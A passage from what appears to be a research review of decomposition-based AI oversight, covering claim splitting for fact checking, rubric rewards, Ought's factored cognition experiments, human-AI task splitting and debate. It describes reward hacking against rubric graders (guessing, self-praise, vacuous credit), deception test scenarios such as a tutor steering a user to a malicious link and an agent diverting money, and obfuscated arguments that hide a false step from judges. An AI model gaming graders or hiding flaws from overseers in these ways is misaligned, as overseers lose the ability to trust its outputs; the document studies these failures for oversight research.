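| PerplexityAI | 0.622 | 0.633 | 0.483 | 0.664 |
| ChatGPT | 0.616 | 0.644 | 0.844 | 0.652 |

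The paper attributes the difference to ChatGPT's claims being more complex and too hard for this checker, but the mix of true and false claims in each set could also explain it. When the checker received worked examples instead of evidence, its accuracy was exactly 0.835 on the ChatGPT claims with all four fixed prompts, and exactly 0.392 on the PerplexityAI claims with three of the four. The checker most likely produced these identical figures by rejecting every claim, which would mean that 83.5% of the ChatGPT claims and 39.2% of the PerplexityAI claims were false. A splitter that only made the checker accept more claims would then seem to help on the PerplexityAI claims and hurt on the ChatGPT claims.

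Magomere and colleagues used labelled sentences to train a small model to split sentences. They first had it imitate a much larger model's splits, then rewarded it for splits that led the checker, MiniCheck, to the right verdict. They also prompt the model to write down any comparison, cause or other relation in a sentence before splitting it. Their reported results are averages over six test settings.

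| Splitter | Subclaims per text | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore prompt | 22.9 | 65.5 |
| VeriScore prompt | 8.3 | 69.8 |
| Learned from confidence | 1.7 | 65.9 |
| Magomere and colleagues | 8.1 | 71.8 |

The trained splitter scored two points higher than the VeriScore prompt. Without training, the new prompt scored 69.2 with the same small model and 71.1 with a 405-billion-parameter model, so training the small model helped slightly more than replacing it with one about fifty times larger. The third row is not a fair test of learning from confidence, because Magomere and colleagues ran that method with its original checker instead of MiniCheck. Its results on Bing Chat's answers are still concerning, because it barely split them and the checker then correctly identified 94% of the supported answers but only 8% of the unsupported ones. With the new splitter, those figures were 61% and 50%.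 Although a checker that passes more than nine in ten unsupported answers would be no use to an overseer, the confidence-based method had the higher F1, at 67.6 compared with 59.2.

Rewarding the splitter only for the checker's verdict had a similar effect. Magomere and colleagues found that the splitter learned to make fewer, larger subclaims. Without the imitation stage, F1 rose from 67.5 to 72.7 on texts like those in the training data but fell from 68.6 to 64.9 on a different collection. With imitation first, the score on the different collection was 66.1. Adding a second reward raised it to 67.2, still slightly below the untrained prompt. For this reward, a model judged each subclaim against a checklist that included whether it named the people and things it was about and kept the necessary qualifiers.

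Once training ends, both learned splitters are fixed decomposers, since the checker's verdicts no longer affect them.

### Rubrics as decompositions

The checklist that Magomere and colleagues used is a rubric, and a rubric is a decomposition too. It splits "a good answer" into separate criteria, and a grader, usually a language model, decides whether the answer meets each one. In the form that *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives, the score is

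R = (w<sub>1</sub>s<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>K</sub>s<sub>K</sub>) / (w<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>K</sub>)

where s<sub>k</sub> is 1 if the answer meets criterion k and 0 if not, and w<sub>k</sub> is the weight of that criterion. The person or model that writes the rubric is the decomposer, the grader does each worker's job, and the weighted average is the recombination.

HealthBench, a well-known example from OpenAI, has 5,000 medical conversations, each with its own physician-written rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) compared three leading models of early 2026 with human experts who had graded medical and scientific answers by such criteria. The models' F1 against the experts was between 79 and 81, which is about how well human graders agree with each other. Among cheaper graders, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority of the three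 models on 92% of criteria, while GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

These figures describe worker error. They show how reliably a model can tell whether an answer meets a criterion, and would be the same if the rubric had left out half of what matters. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which someone asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the only criterion is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. One answer adds that this reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and another adds an irrelevant remark about how the product dissolves in acid. Both get full marks. The first addition is false, because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. The rubric has no criterion that would catch this error, and the paper treats the addition as a merit that the rubric overlooks.

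### Why a missing criterion does more harm in training

Developers also use rubrics to train models. *MetaRubric* (2026) summarizes one such method, Rubrics as Rewards by Gunjal and colleagues, which gives each open-ended question its own criteria and uses an answer's score on them as the reward in reinforcement learning. The model generates several answers to a question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

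A hypothetical rubric lists ten facts, gives one point for each, and has no penalty for false statements. A careful answer that contains six of the facts and nothing false scores 6. A second answer adds eight guesses to those six facts. Two of the guesses are on the list and three are false, so it scores 8. If the rubric is used only to evaluate existing models that seldom guess, it will give a few answers the wrong score but still rank the models fairly well. If it is used in training, guesses that match the list raise the reward and false ones don't lower it, so the model learns to guess more and wrongly scored answers become common.

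Rezaei and colleagues put a limit on the damage in a single training step. They assume that the true value of an answer is a weighted sum over all the criteria that matter, and that the rubric contains only some of them. Let w<sub>I</sub> be the weights of the missing ones. The true direction of improvement, g<sub>U</sub>, and the direction that the rubric gives, g<sub>R</sub>, then satisfy

‖g<sub>U</sub> − g<sub>R</sub>‖ ≤ S × (|w<sub>I,1</sub>| + |w<sub>I,2</sub>| + …)

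where S measures how strongly the model's probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. The missing criteria can shift an answer's reward by at most their total weight, and the bound follows from that. It is a worst case. If answers that meet the written criteria usually meet the missing ones as well, the two directions may be close together, and the trouble starts when the model finds answers that meet the first at the expense of the second. The bound also covers only one step, and assumes that the grader makes no mistakes.

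Mahmoud and colleagues measured the effects over a whole training run. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 scientific questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as grader and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. The three leading models formed a separate panel that was not used in training. This design distinguishes grader errors from rubric errors. If the panel applies the same rubric and disagrees with the grader, the grader is probably wrong. The rubric is at fault when the panel prefers one answer with the rubric and the other without it.

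Worker error was large with the weak grader and grew during training. At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. Scores on HealthBench, which was not used in training, were consistent with the panel's judgments. With the weak grader, they peaked partway through training and then fell by a quarter of the gain, while with the strong grader they were still rising at the end.

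The largest group of wrong credits, about a third of the more than 53,000, came from criteria that required two things when the answer supplied only one. The grader had instructions to reject such answers. Splitting these criteria in two would be a rare case where a finer split plainly helps.

Using a stronger grader did not fix the other problem. After a model was trained on medical questions with the strong grader, the panel of three models preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when applying the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when judging without a rubric.

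| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted about 13,000 criteria from these rubrics and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Another 8.6% went to criteria that depend on whether statements are true or on leaving something out. During training, the share of criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Its answers grew longer and contained more factual claims, including more false ones.

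Rubrics can easily end up like this because an expert can list what a good answer should mention, but not every way an answer can mislead or go off topic. HealthBench's physicians also put most of the weight, 76.1%, on things to include.

The evidence for a causal link is incomplete. Nobody in this experiment retrained the model with a different balance of criteria, and each setting was run only once. The judges that preferred the original answers were also models, which might undervalue a thorough answer that a doctor would want. But the same judges gave opposite verdicts with and without the rubric, which is hard to explain unless the rubric leaves out much of what their verdicts otherwise depend on. The strong grader reduced the damage. In science, overall quality fell by 0.31 points with the strong grader and by 1.65 with the weak one, though even with the strong grader, judges without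 a rubric preferred the trained model on only 37.6% of questions.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a simple warning sign for worker error. They had the model answer with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. This likelihood should rise as long as training is teaching the model to meet the rubric's criteria. In every run, it peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the weak grader's score was highest at or near the end and so never gave a reason to stop. However, the panel's score here uses the rubric, so the warning sign can't reveal a criterion missing from the rubric.

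### Changing the rubric during training

Some remedies leave the rubric as it is. *Rubric Dropout* describes training that omits a random part of the criteria at every step. *RubricArmor* (2026) explains that the model therefore never trains on the same rubric twice. This makes it harder for the model to cater to one grader's habits, but because dropout only removes criteria, it can't supply one that nobody wrote. *RubricArmor* makes a similar objection to most existing remedies, which act during training and leave the rubric's faults in place. Its own method looks for those faults and repairs them before training begins.

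Repairs made in advance can't cover every trick a model will discover later. Rezaei and colleagues mention answers containing self-praise, such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which graders tend to believe. *MetaRubric* describes a related fault, "vacuous credit", in which a grader gives a high score for empty assurances or generic safety advice even though the required content is entirely missing.

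OnlineRubrics, the method of Rezaei and colleagues, therefore adds criteria during training. For each question, it takes eight answers from the current model and eight from an earlier version and compares them in pairs. Another model lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria, based only on what the answers contain. After duplicates are removed, about eight new criteria are added to the rubric for that training step, a substantial addition to human-written rubrics that had between 10 and 18 criteria on average. OnlineRubrics improved results by up to 8% over training with the original rubrics alone, on public benchmarks and on expert questions whose rubrics contained none of the added criteria.

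Unlike a rubric written once, which is a fixed decomposer in this report's terms, OnlineRubrics changes the split in response to the answers. But it relies on differences between the current and earlier models' answers, so comparing them will not reveal a false statement that both models make.

Other systems base their criteria on the model's observed faults. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes DR Tulu, which detects tricks as they appear in training and adds negative rules against them. This addresses the shortage of criteria about what to avoid. *MetaRubric* revises criteria in response to the model's errors and changes the weights of groups of criteria, while preserving the intent of the original rubric. The survey also describes StitchCUDA, a system for writing programs, which combines the rubric with a reward for working code, so that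 code that only looks good on the rubric gets no reward.

A working program provides an outside standard, but most questions that need a rubric have no such standard. Without one, methods for revising a rubric depend on a judge who can recognize a bad answer even when it meets every criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel could do this for medical answers of ordinary length. When nobody can judge the work as a whole, a missing criterion could keep shaping the model unnoticed.

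## Experiments with people working on split tasks

Ought first tried factored cognition with people in the autumn of 2018, using puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems need both a mathematical insight and a working program. One problem is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document of notes and a code editor, and then a new player who had seen none of the earlier work took over.

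The 103 volunteer programmers started 40 problems, spent a total of 48 hours on them and solved four. They averaged 72 minutes per problem, and Ought estimated that one of its players working alone would need between 20 and 90 minutes. But the time was spread unevenly, and 15 of the problems were worked on by at most five players, for no more than 50 minutes in total, so some of the failures were unfinished work.

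The longest chain, of 41 players, made good progress but failed for another reason. One line of its program gave a digit the wrong starting value, and nobody had fixed it by the time the last player stopped. The program was too large for a player to understand it and find the bug in ten minutes. This was a worker error, and splitting the work by time made it very hard to correct. Assigning someone a single function to test might have exposed it.

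In Liu's text games, giving each new agent the complete record removed the loss from handoffs. The relay players also had the complete record, but it could run to ten pages, and one player recalled spending whole turns reading it. That player made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step that could be done without understanding the rest, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

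Ought concluded only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient at these problems in a relay than when working alone. It had not rigorously compared the two, and its players might have become better at dividing the work with practice.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

In 2019 Ought moved from chains to trees, using software that showed each person one subtask and nothing else. It also tested whether people could judge an argument in pieces. In the experiment that Ought (2020) describes, an expert read a film review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built the best case for the claim out of subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step of the case and estimated how likely that step's conclusion was. If any step failed,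 the whole claim failed. (In debate, a related proposal, the judge usually sees the entire exchange.)

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims, each with quotations, in separate steps | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have been 51% accurate. Ought also chose the cut-offs after seeing the results, separately for each row, so the figures overstate the method's accuracy. With three other cut-offs, accuracy in the last row was 67%, 59% and 55%. The best setting came close to using only the lowest judge's rating for each step, and rejected the claim if any of those ratings was below 23%. A rule like that catches more false claims, but one careless judge can cause a true claim to be rejected. The data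 don't show that the two-level trees were better than quotations alone.

With a less extreme cut-off, the judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they overlooked missing evidence that the claim needed. One false claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading, but none of them connected the two. The reviewer actually wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history. This is a lost relation, as in the drug example. The second expert could not point it out, because the rules allowed only quotations and no sentence in the review stated the flaw.

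Other steps lacked context. A claim that a film was about high-school activists rested on quotations calling them "kids" and "brats", which the reviewer meant as insults to immature adults. Ought describes the pattern with probabilities. If *S* is the false claim, *q* the quotation and *t* the full review, then

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

A judge who trusts the quotation is reasoning correctly from the text on the screen. The information needed to correct it may be spread across a 5,000-character review, with no 200-character extract that would be enough.

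The judges also rejected 12 true claims, and in eight of those cases mistakes by the expert who built the tree contributed substantially. These experts were Ought employees who had read the whole review, chosen claims that suited small trees and wanted the argument to succeed. Even so, the most common cause of these rejections was evidence too indirect or ambiguous for a small tree. For example, a reviewer may convey admiration over two paragraphs without writing that the film is good.

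### Summaries of whole books

In the best-known large test from this period, people supervised a model that worked through a tree of tasks. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize novels of more than 100,000 words. The model could read only about 1,500 words at a time, so a simple program served as a fixed decomposer and cut each book into chunks. The model summarized the chunks, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary was left. The program also supplied earlier summaries from the same level to give later chunks some context.

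Splitting the task let people supervise by writing or comparing summaries of short passages. Having them read whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

But the quality of the summaries fell towards the top of the tree. Readers rated the summaries of whole books clearly lower than the output of any single subtask. During training, they had judged each summary only against the text the model had received for that step, so a higher summary was not marked down for faithfully repeating an error from a lower one. Wu and colleagues write that such errors compound at each level. Quality also declined in a test where another model answered questions about the stories using only the summaries. Its answers scored 21.0 for overlap with the correct ones when it had the summaries from one level below the top, and 18.5 when it had the final summary. Some of that loss occurs because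 the final summary is much shorter.

On 40 popular books from 2020, a little over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, but the model's average was well below that of summaries by people who had read the books. A model trained on every level of the tree did no better than one trained only on the first dozen or so chunks and their joint summary. Wu and colleagues did not establish why, but they suspected that the upper levels kept receiving unfamiliar input because each model's own lower summaries differed from the ones it had trained on. A learner that copies an expert has much the same problem when it drifts into situations the expert never demonstrated.

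They traced other errors to the split. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance, but the model's chunk lacked that context, so it reported a marriage proposal. Details that become important only later, as in a mystery, are also easy to drop. Moving the chunk boundaries at random changed the final summaries considerably.

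Splitting the text more cleverly might have kept the dance in context, but Wu and colleagues doubted that it would solve everything. A novel can build up resentment between two characters through small signs, each too minor to include in a chapter summary, so the resentment can be lost without any worker making a mistake. Ought's judges had the same difficulty with the admiring film review. Later models can take in a whole novel at once, which removes the original reason for cutting it up, but an overseer who still has to read in pieces faces the same problem.

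### Repairing a split when the answers are known

Ought's last major study in this line let people change the decomposition. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes work on Elicit, Ought's research assistant, which answered questions about scientific papers in two steps. One model picked the most relevant paragraph, and another answered from it. The developers ran this split on papers with known answers, used a record of every model call to find where each wrong answer started, fixed that step, and repeated the process. These are the results on papers held back for testing.

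| Question about the paper | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 25% | 65% |
| Which groups did the trial compare? | 55% | 86% |
| How well did participants keep to the treatment? | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing research | 38% | 69% |

The records showed that the answering model was seldom the main source of errors. On the question about keeping to the treatment, 51 errors (80%) were answers that the paper didn't mention the subject when it did. In all 51, the selected paragraph lacked the information, so the answering model was correct given its input. In a gold-input test, where the developers supplied the right passages by hand, accuracy rose from 53% to 77%. Their finished system reached 70%, recovering about 17 of those 24 points, partly by selecting several paragraphs and partly by adding worked examples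 to the answering step.

Adding stages did not reliably improve accuracy. With better selection alone, accuracy on that question was 61%. Adding a step to discard unneeded paragraphs lowered it to 54%, as did adding a step meant to make each extract understandable on its own.

The developers' intuitions about how to split were also unreliable. For the placebo question, they had copied their own way of reading a paper, listing the groups in the trial, describing each one and checking whether any received a placebo. They combined this with a cruder method that asked about every paragraph separately. Nearly all the improvement came from the crude method. The elaborate one never produced a firm yes, because it repeatedly led to the conclusion that participants might have guessed their group. A short program that searched for words like "placebo" did almost as well on this question, at 94%, though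 it could describe the placebo only 10% of the time.

Without the records, nobody would have known which half of the system was working. But correct answers were always available for comparison, and some of the test sets were small (20 trials for describing the placebo). An overseer without such answers could still read the record of any call, but wouldn't know which records to open.

### The dispute over whether people can split most problems

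John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that people can't split most problems well enough for oversight to depend on it. He accepts that some work divides neatly, as in production lines and competitive markets with many interchangeable products. But a plan to align AI by splitting the problem has to divide every part of it, and then every part of those parts, so a single part that people can't divide could make the whole plan fail. It also doesn't count as success if a group of 100 solves a problem because one member did most of it alone, since the proposal needs each person's share to be small and simple.

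Wentworth's evidence is mostly from organizations. Start-ups of about 20 people, whose members broadly want the same thing, still have plenty of trouble coordinating. He thinks much of the difficulty is working out which contribution caused a success or failure, and that this is hard even if nobody is trying to take undeserved credit.

He also worries that in a very large tree, a worker near the bottom could ignore the assigned question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else, with a persuasive argument attached. Readers who find it convincing would pass it up. Even if nobody is malicious, the message that reaches the top may be the most persuasive of an enormous number, because people pass more persuasive messages further up whether or not they are true.

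The worry depends on how well readers at each level can recognize a bad message, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose one bottom-level answer in 10,000 is a message of this kind. A tree that splits every question in three, ten levels deep, has 59,049 bottom-level questions and so about six such messages. If each reader passes one on with a probability of 90%, each message has a 35% chance of reaching the top, and on average two do. If each reader stops it half the time, the average falls to 0.006. A tree that is safe with good readers may therefore let many bad messages through if its readers are slightly worse.

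Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written on alignment, objected that evidence from human institutions may not apply to factored cognition. In its idealized version, the workers are copies of one person. Economists attribute most of the waste in organizations to members' conflicting interests, which copies with shared aims would not have. Adding copies would also take almost no resources, so any amount of labour could go into coordination. Dai was sceptical of the scheme, but thought Wentworth had not explained why shared aims and unlimited labour would not be enough.

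Wentworth replied that incentives are only half of what institutions supply. People also learn from prices, for example, what things cost others, which is useful even when everyone has the same goal. Another participant supported this with an example from early in the pandemic. The members of a shared house, who trusted one another to be honest, had spent hours each week negotiating rules about infection risk. They then agreed on a price for each unit of risk a person brought home, and most of the negotiation stopped. Dai answered that the effort spent on negotiation might not matter much to a tree with free labour. Somebody else proposed giving 90% or 99% of that labour to designing incentives and checking the other workers. Wentworth thought those jobs looked about as hard as aligning AI.

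Ought's experiments fit Wentworth's side a little better. The relay players all wanted to solve the puzzle, and the experts who built trees for true claims wanted the judges to accept them. Their failures came from too little time, missing context and badly chosen subclaims, not from conflicts of interest. But labour was far from unlimited and the trees had only two levels, so the experiments provide little evidence about Dai's second point or about selection in very large trees.

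Using copies may also make the selection problem worse, because a message that fools one copy will probably fool the rest, as Christiano warned. Copies with the same aims would have one less reason to mislead each other, but their shared blind spots would make accidentally misleading messages harder to stop. Another commenter suggested avoiding the problem by using such trees only for questions where experiments can test many of the sub-answers. Readers could then judge those sub-answers by test results as well as by how persuasive they are.

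### Handing people the difficult pieces

Two studies from 2026 tested a different division of labour, in which a model splits the task, does most of the pieces and gives people those where its confidence is low. The hope is that people and models make different mistakes and so judge better together than either does alone.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, split questions between GPT-5-mini and paid members of the public. The model divided each question into about nine subtasks, answered each one, and rated its confidence from 0 to 1. People had to answer the subtasks rated below 0.8, and the model then combined everything into a final answer. The researchers tested this on the questions where the model's overall confidence was lowest. The table compares the majority answer of people working alone with the final answer from the split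 task.

| Questions | People alone | With the split | Subtasks sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of searchable facts | 45% | 55% | 48.6% |
| Long stories | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 0% | 18.2% | 32.6% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 28.3% | 26.1% | 23.0% |
| Graduate-level science | 50% | 8.3% | 21.2% |
| Deception: a tutor with a hidden aim | 57% | 0% | 4.0% |
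| Deception: sabotage by an agent | 17% | 0% | 2.3% |
| Deception: false claims in conversation | 100% | 0% | 12.5% |

Some rows are based on about a dozen questions or fewer, and the gain on Humanity's Last Exam comes from two correct answers. Still, the first row is a plausible success. A question about a politician who took office in the year of two other events can be split into separate searches, and splitting scored higher than both people and the model, which scored 30% alone. The second row's apparently better result only equalled the model's own score, and people answered almost none of those subtasks.

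The deception questions asked whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. In one, a tutor secretly tried to get a user to click a malicious link while discussing gardening, and the model produced ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. In another, an agent was moving money to an unauthorized account, and the 14 subtasks dealt with spreadsheet columns and payment checks. None of the subtasks covered whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, which was the original question. The model answered nearly all the subtasks itself, with high confidence, so the people who might have noticed something wrong were rarely consulted. Some logic puzzles failed similarly, with subtasks that translated every statement into symbols but none that solved the puzzle.

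On all these hard questions, with each person's answers counted separately, people were right about 28% of the time working alone and 26% with the split. The model alone scored 68.9% on the full set of 952 test questions. Choosing between its answer and the human one by confidence raised the score to 69.3% with unassisted people and 69.2% with the split. These differences are far too small for the study to detect reliably.

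The follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, changed the procedure to keep the overall objective clear. The model, now Gemini 3 Flash, had to state that objective and explain why each subtask mattered to it. It could divide unresolved subtasks again, and the person reviewed the final answer. On the same kind of sabotage transcripts, majority votes of three people were right 71.7% of the time when the task was split and about 61% when it was not, so the complete failure did not recur. Gemini alone was also right 71.7% of the time.

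Over all 3,957 questions, the split raised people's accuracy from 62.5% to 64.5%. Where Gemini was right, they improved by 11.5 points. Where it was wrong, they fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Gemini was wrong on about 36.5% of questions, so the share of all questions on which a person could correct it went from

0.365 × 0.362 = 13.2% to 0.365 × 0.218 = 8.0%

People became more accurate mainly by agreeing with the model more often, but an overseer who only repeats the model's errors adds nothing to it. The researchers did not assign people to the two conditions at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the change.

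The reason probably lies in the subtasks themselves. On one set of questions, the model had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, and most sessions had none left blank. One task was to pick the better of two replies to a user worried about streaming television. The model supplied subquestions, such as which reply showed more empathy, and answered them in favour of the same reply, which made its preference look like the result of step-by-step reasoning. All three people who worked with the subtasks chose that reply, whereas all three working alone had picked the other one, which was correct.

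In another case, splitting the task lost an answer the model already had. The question asked for a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a certain singer and 60 years after a certain producer. Gemini's own final answer, Nicolas Winding Refn, was correct, but the procedure showed people only the subtasks. The three subtasks each started from a different filled-in fact about an early film-maker and led to three different wrong directors. For one subtask, Refn's name came up in the first round with only 60% confidence, so the system left that subtask blank.

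A perfect referee, choosing between the answers of unassisted people and the model Claude Sonnet, would have been right on 78.0% of questions, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. The researchers tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measure and human condition to find a practical referee. Even when they used the test results to pick the best rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below always using either the people or Sonnet, whichever was better.

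## Debate and arguments whose faulty step cannot be found

Debate gives one participant the job of attacking the split, which nobody had a reason to do in most of the systems described so far. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other while a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In the recursive form, one side splits its claim into subclaims and the other picks the subclaim it thinks is wrong. The first side must then split that subclaim, and so on until the disputed point is small enough for the judge to settle.

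*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI reviewer contesting a large change to a program. The reviewer objects to what one function returns, then to one of that function's library calls, and finally to the version of the library in use. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code.

In a debate, the objections determine what gets split next, so the decomposition is adaptive. A debate also takes little work to judge, because it follows only one path down the tree, however large the tree is, and ends at one small claim. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the researcher Beth Barnes contrasts this with iterated amplification, where the system passes on all the subtasks.

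### Contesting the split itself

A critic can't expose the flaw in the drug split from the first section by picking a subclaim to challenge, because all three subclaims are true and the critic loses whichever one it picks. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes this problem arising in 2020 tests of debate with people in all the roles. A dishonest debater could make a series of correct claims that were misleading when taken together.

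To fix this, they added one more question to every round: given these subclaims and answers, which overall answer is better? The critic can contest that question like any other and point out that nobody compared the drugs. The second expert in Ought's film-review experiment could not make such an objection, and a fixed decomposer never faces one.

This should catch decomposition errors that a fixed decomposer misses, if the critic notices the fault, gains by reporting it and can explain it to the judge. The critic also has to know which branch to follow. The original theory took this for granted because it assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Such debaters could lead a judge with little time to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters,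 a judge can essentially trust only what the debaters would have had the resources to verify in full.

### One bad step among many

They reached this conclusion after finding that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that nobody can locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number made by multiplying two secret primes. A quick test shows it has factors, but finding them is thought to be infeasible. A dishonest debater says it has none and splits this claim into "no factor is smaller than X" and "no factor is larger than X", choosing X so that the two look equally likely. The honest debater knows at least one of these is false but can't say which without factoring the number.

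The same trick works without any cryptography. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim F. It picks a statement A that neither side can settle, with an even chance of being true, and argues as follows:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Because F is false, exactly one of these steps is wrong. The first is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true. The debater can defend each step in the same way, using a new unsettled statement each time. Each round doubles the number of steps and leaves exactly one wrong, so after seven rounds one of 128 steps is wrong.

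A similar argument might have 100 steps, all of which have to hold. One is false, but each looks 99% credible to the debaters and the judge. Even if the judge can settle any single step by examining it closely, a critic who knows only that one step is false has to pick a step at random, and has a 1% chance of picking the false one. The judge would have to examine 90 steps for a 90% chance of finding it.

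An honest argument might also have 100 steps that each look 99% credible, all of them true. A debate about any one of its steps would find nothing wrong, but so would 99% of debates about a single step of the dishonest argument. The credibility figures are the same for both arguments, so a judge who relies on them has to accept both or reject both. The figures also don't determine how likely it is that all 100 steps are true. If the doubts about the steps were independent, the chance would be 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 37%. But it could also be zero, if exactly one step is always false, or 99%, if the steps are either all true or all false.

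The faulty step is harder to find in natural-language debates. Barnes and Christiano could construct dishonest arguments with well-hidden flaws for every physics question they had been studying, including problems about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the flaw without checking every step. Rejecting long arguments would not have helped, because honest ones were long too. Two honest arguments already had about 30 steps each when less than half complete, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a step to favour the honest side. However, they had not systematically shown the dishonest arguments to other experts, who might have found the flaws.

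An obfuscated argument is not a decomposition error in the sense used so far, since correct answers to all 100 steps would expose it. The problem arises because the split replaces a question the debaters can answer with 100 questions, some of which they can't. In the discussion under the post, one participant describes an equivalent problem in iterated amplification, where the split includes questions the model does not know how to answer. Without unpacking the whole tree, nobody can reliably tell the wrong answer it produces from the right answer of a good tree.

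One possible solution is to require debaters to write out the complete argument in steps a person can judge. However, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this argument can be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

### Betting on probabilities instead of naming the flaw

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, no longer requires the critic to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, splits claims. The estimator, Bob, only has to say how likely each one is. A debate goes like this:

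1. Alice states whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's figure for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how their truth depends on one another.
4. An agreed rule works out what these imply for the current claim. If they differ from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference. If they differ in the other direction, she loses.
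5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the process repeats.
6. At the bottom, human judgement replaces Bob's new probabilities as the standard.

Bob's payoff is always the opposite of Alice's, and later rounds carry larger stakes.

Bob can answer the 100-step argument by saying that exactly one step is false and that each step is equally likely to be the false one. Every step then has a 99% probability of being true, which is consistent with his view that the conclusion is false. If Alice picks a step and bets that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 in the 99 cases out of 100 where the step is true and loses 0.99 in the other, which averages to zero. Betting that 99% is too high also averages to zero. Bob doesn't know where the flaw is, but this no longer matters as long as Alice doesn't know either.

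If Alice did know which step was false, she could bet that 99% was too high for it and win 0.99. A commenter asked about this case in the replies to *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary of the method by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025). Irving answered that in the theory, both sides have the same heuristics, as when they are copies of one model. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, he expects there to be arguments that she can navigate but Bob can't defend against.

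### Which honest arguments survive

Bob can use the same vagueness against a true argument. If all 100 steps are correct, he can still say that exactly one is false, and no single estimate is then off by more than 1%. Honest arguments therefore have to meet a stability condition. Suppose that each subclaim's answer differs from the truth with probability at most ε, and that the errors may coincide in any way. A split is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

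P(conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

A small ρ means that the conclusion can't change unless some subclaim has a substantial chance of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. If 66 of 99 studies did, at least 17 of those 66 have to be wrong to overturn the majority. Choosing the 17 at random gives each of the 66 a 17/66 chance (about 26%) of being wrong and changes the conclusion every time, so ρ is 66/17.

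| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 studies support the drug | 17 of 66 | 3.9 |
| 50 of 99 studies support the drug | 1 of 50 | 50 |
| All 100 steps of a proof are correct | 1 of 100 | 100 |

Arranging the proof as a tree doesn't help, because ρ multiplies from level to level. If each claim depends on two others, ρ is 2 at each split, so over seven levels it reaches 2<sup>7</sup> = 128, the number of steps at the bottom.

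The main theorem covers a tree with *d* levels and has two parts. If an honest Alice can answer every subclaim she raises and her splits are ρ-stable, then on nearly all questions her expected payoff is at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>, whatever Bob does. And for any Alice, honest or not, there is a Bob who holds her average payoff to at most

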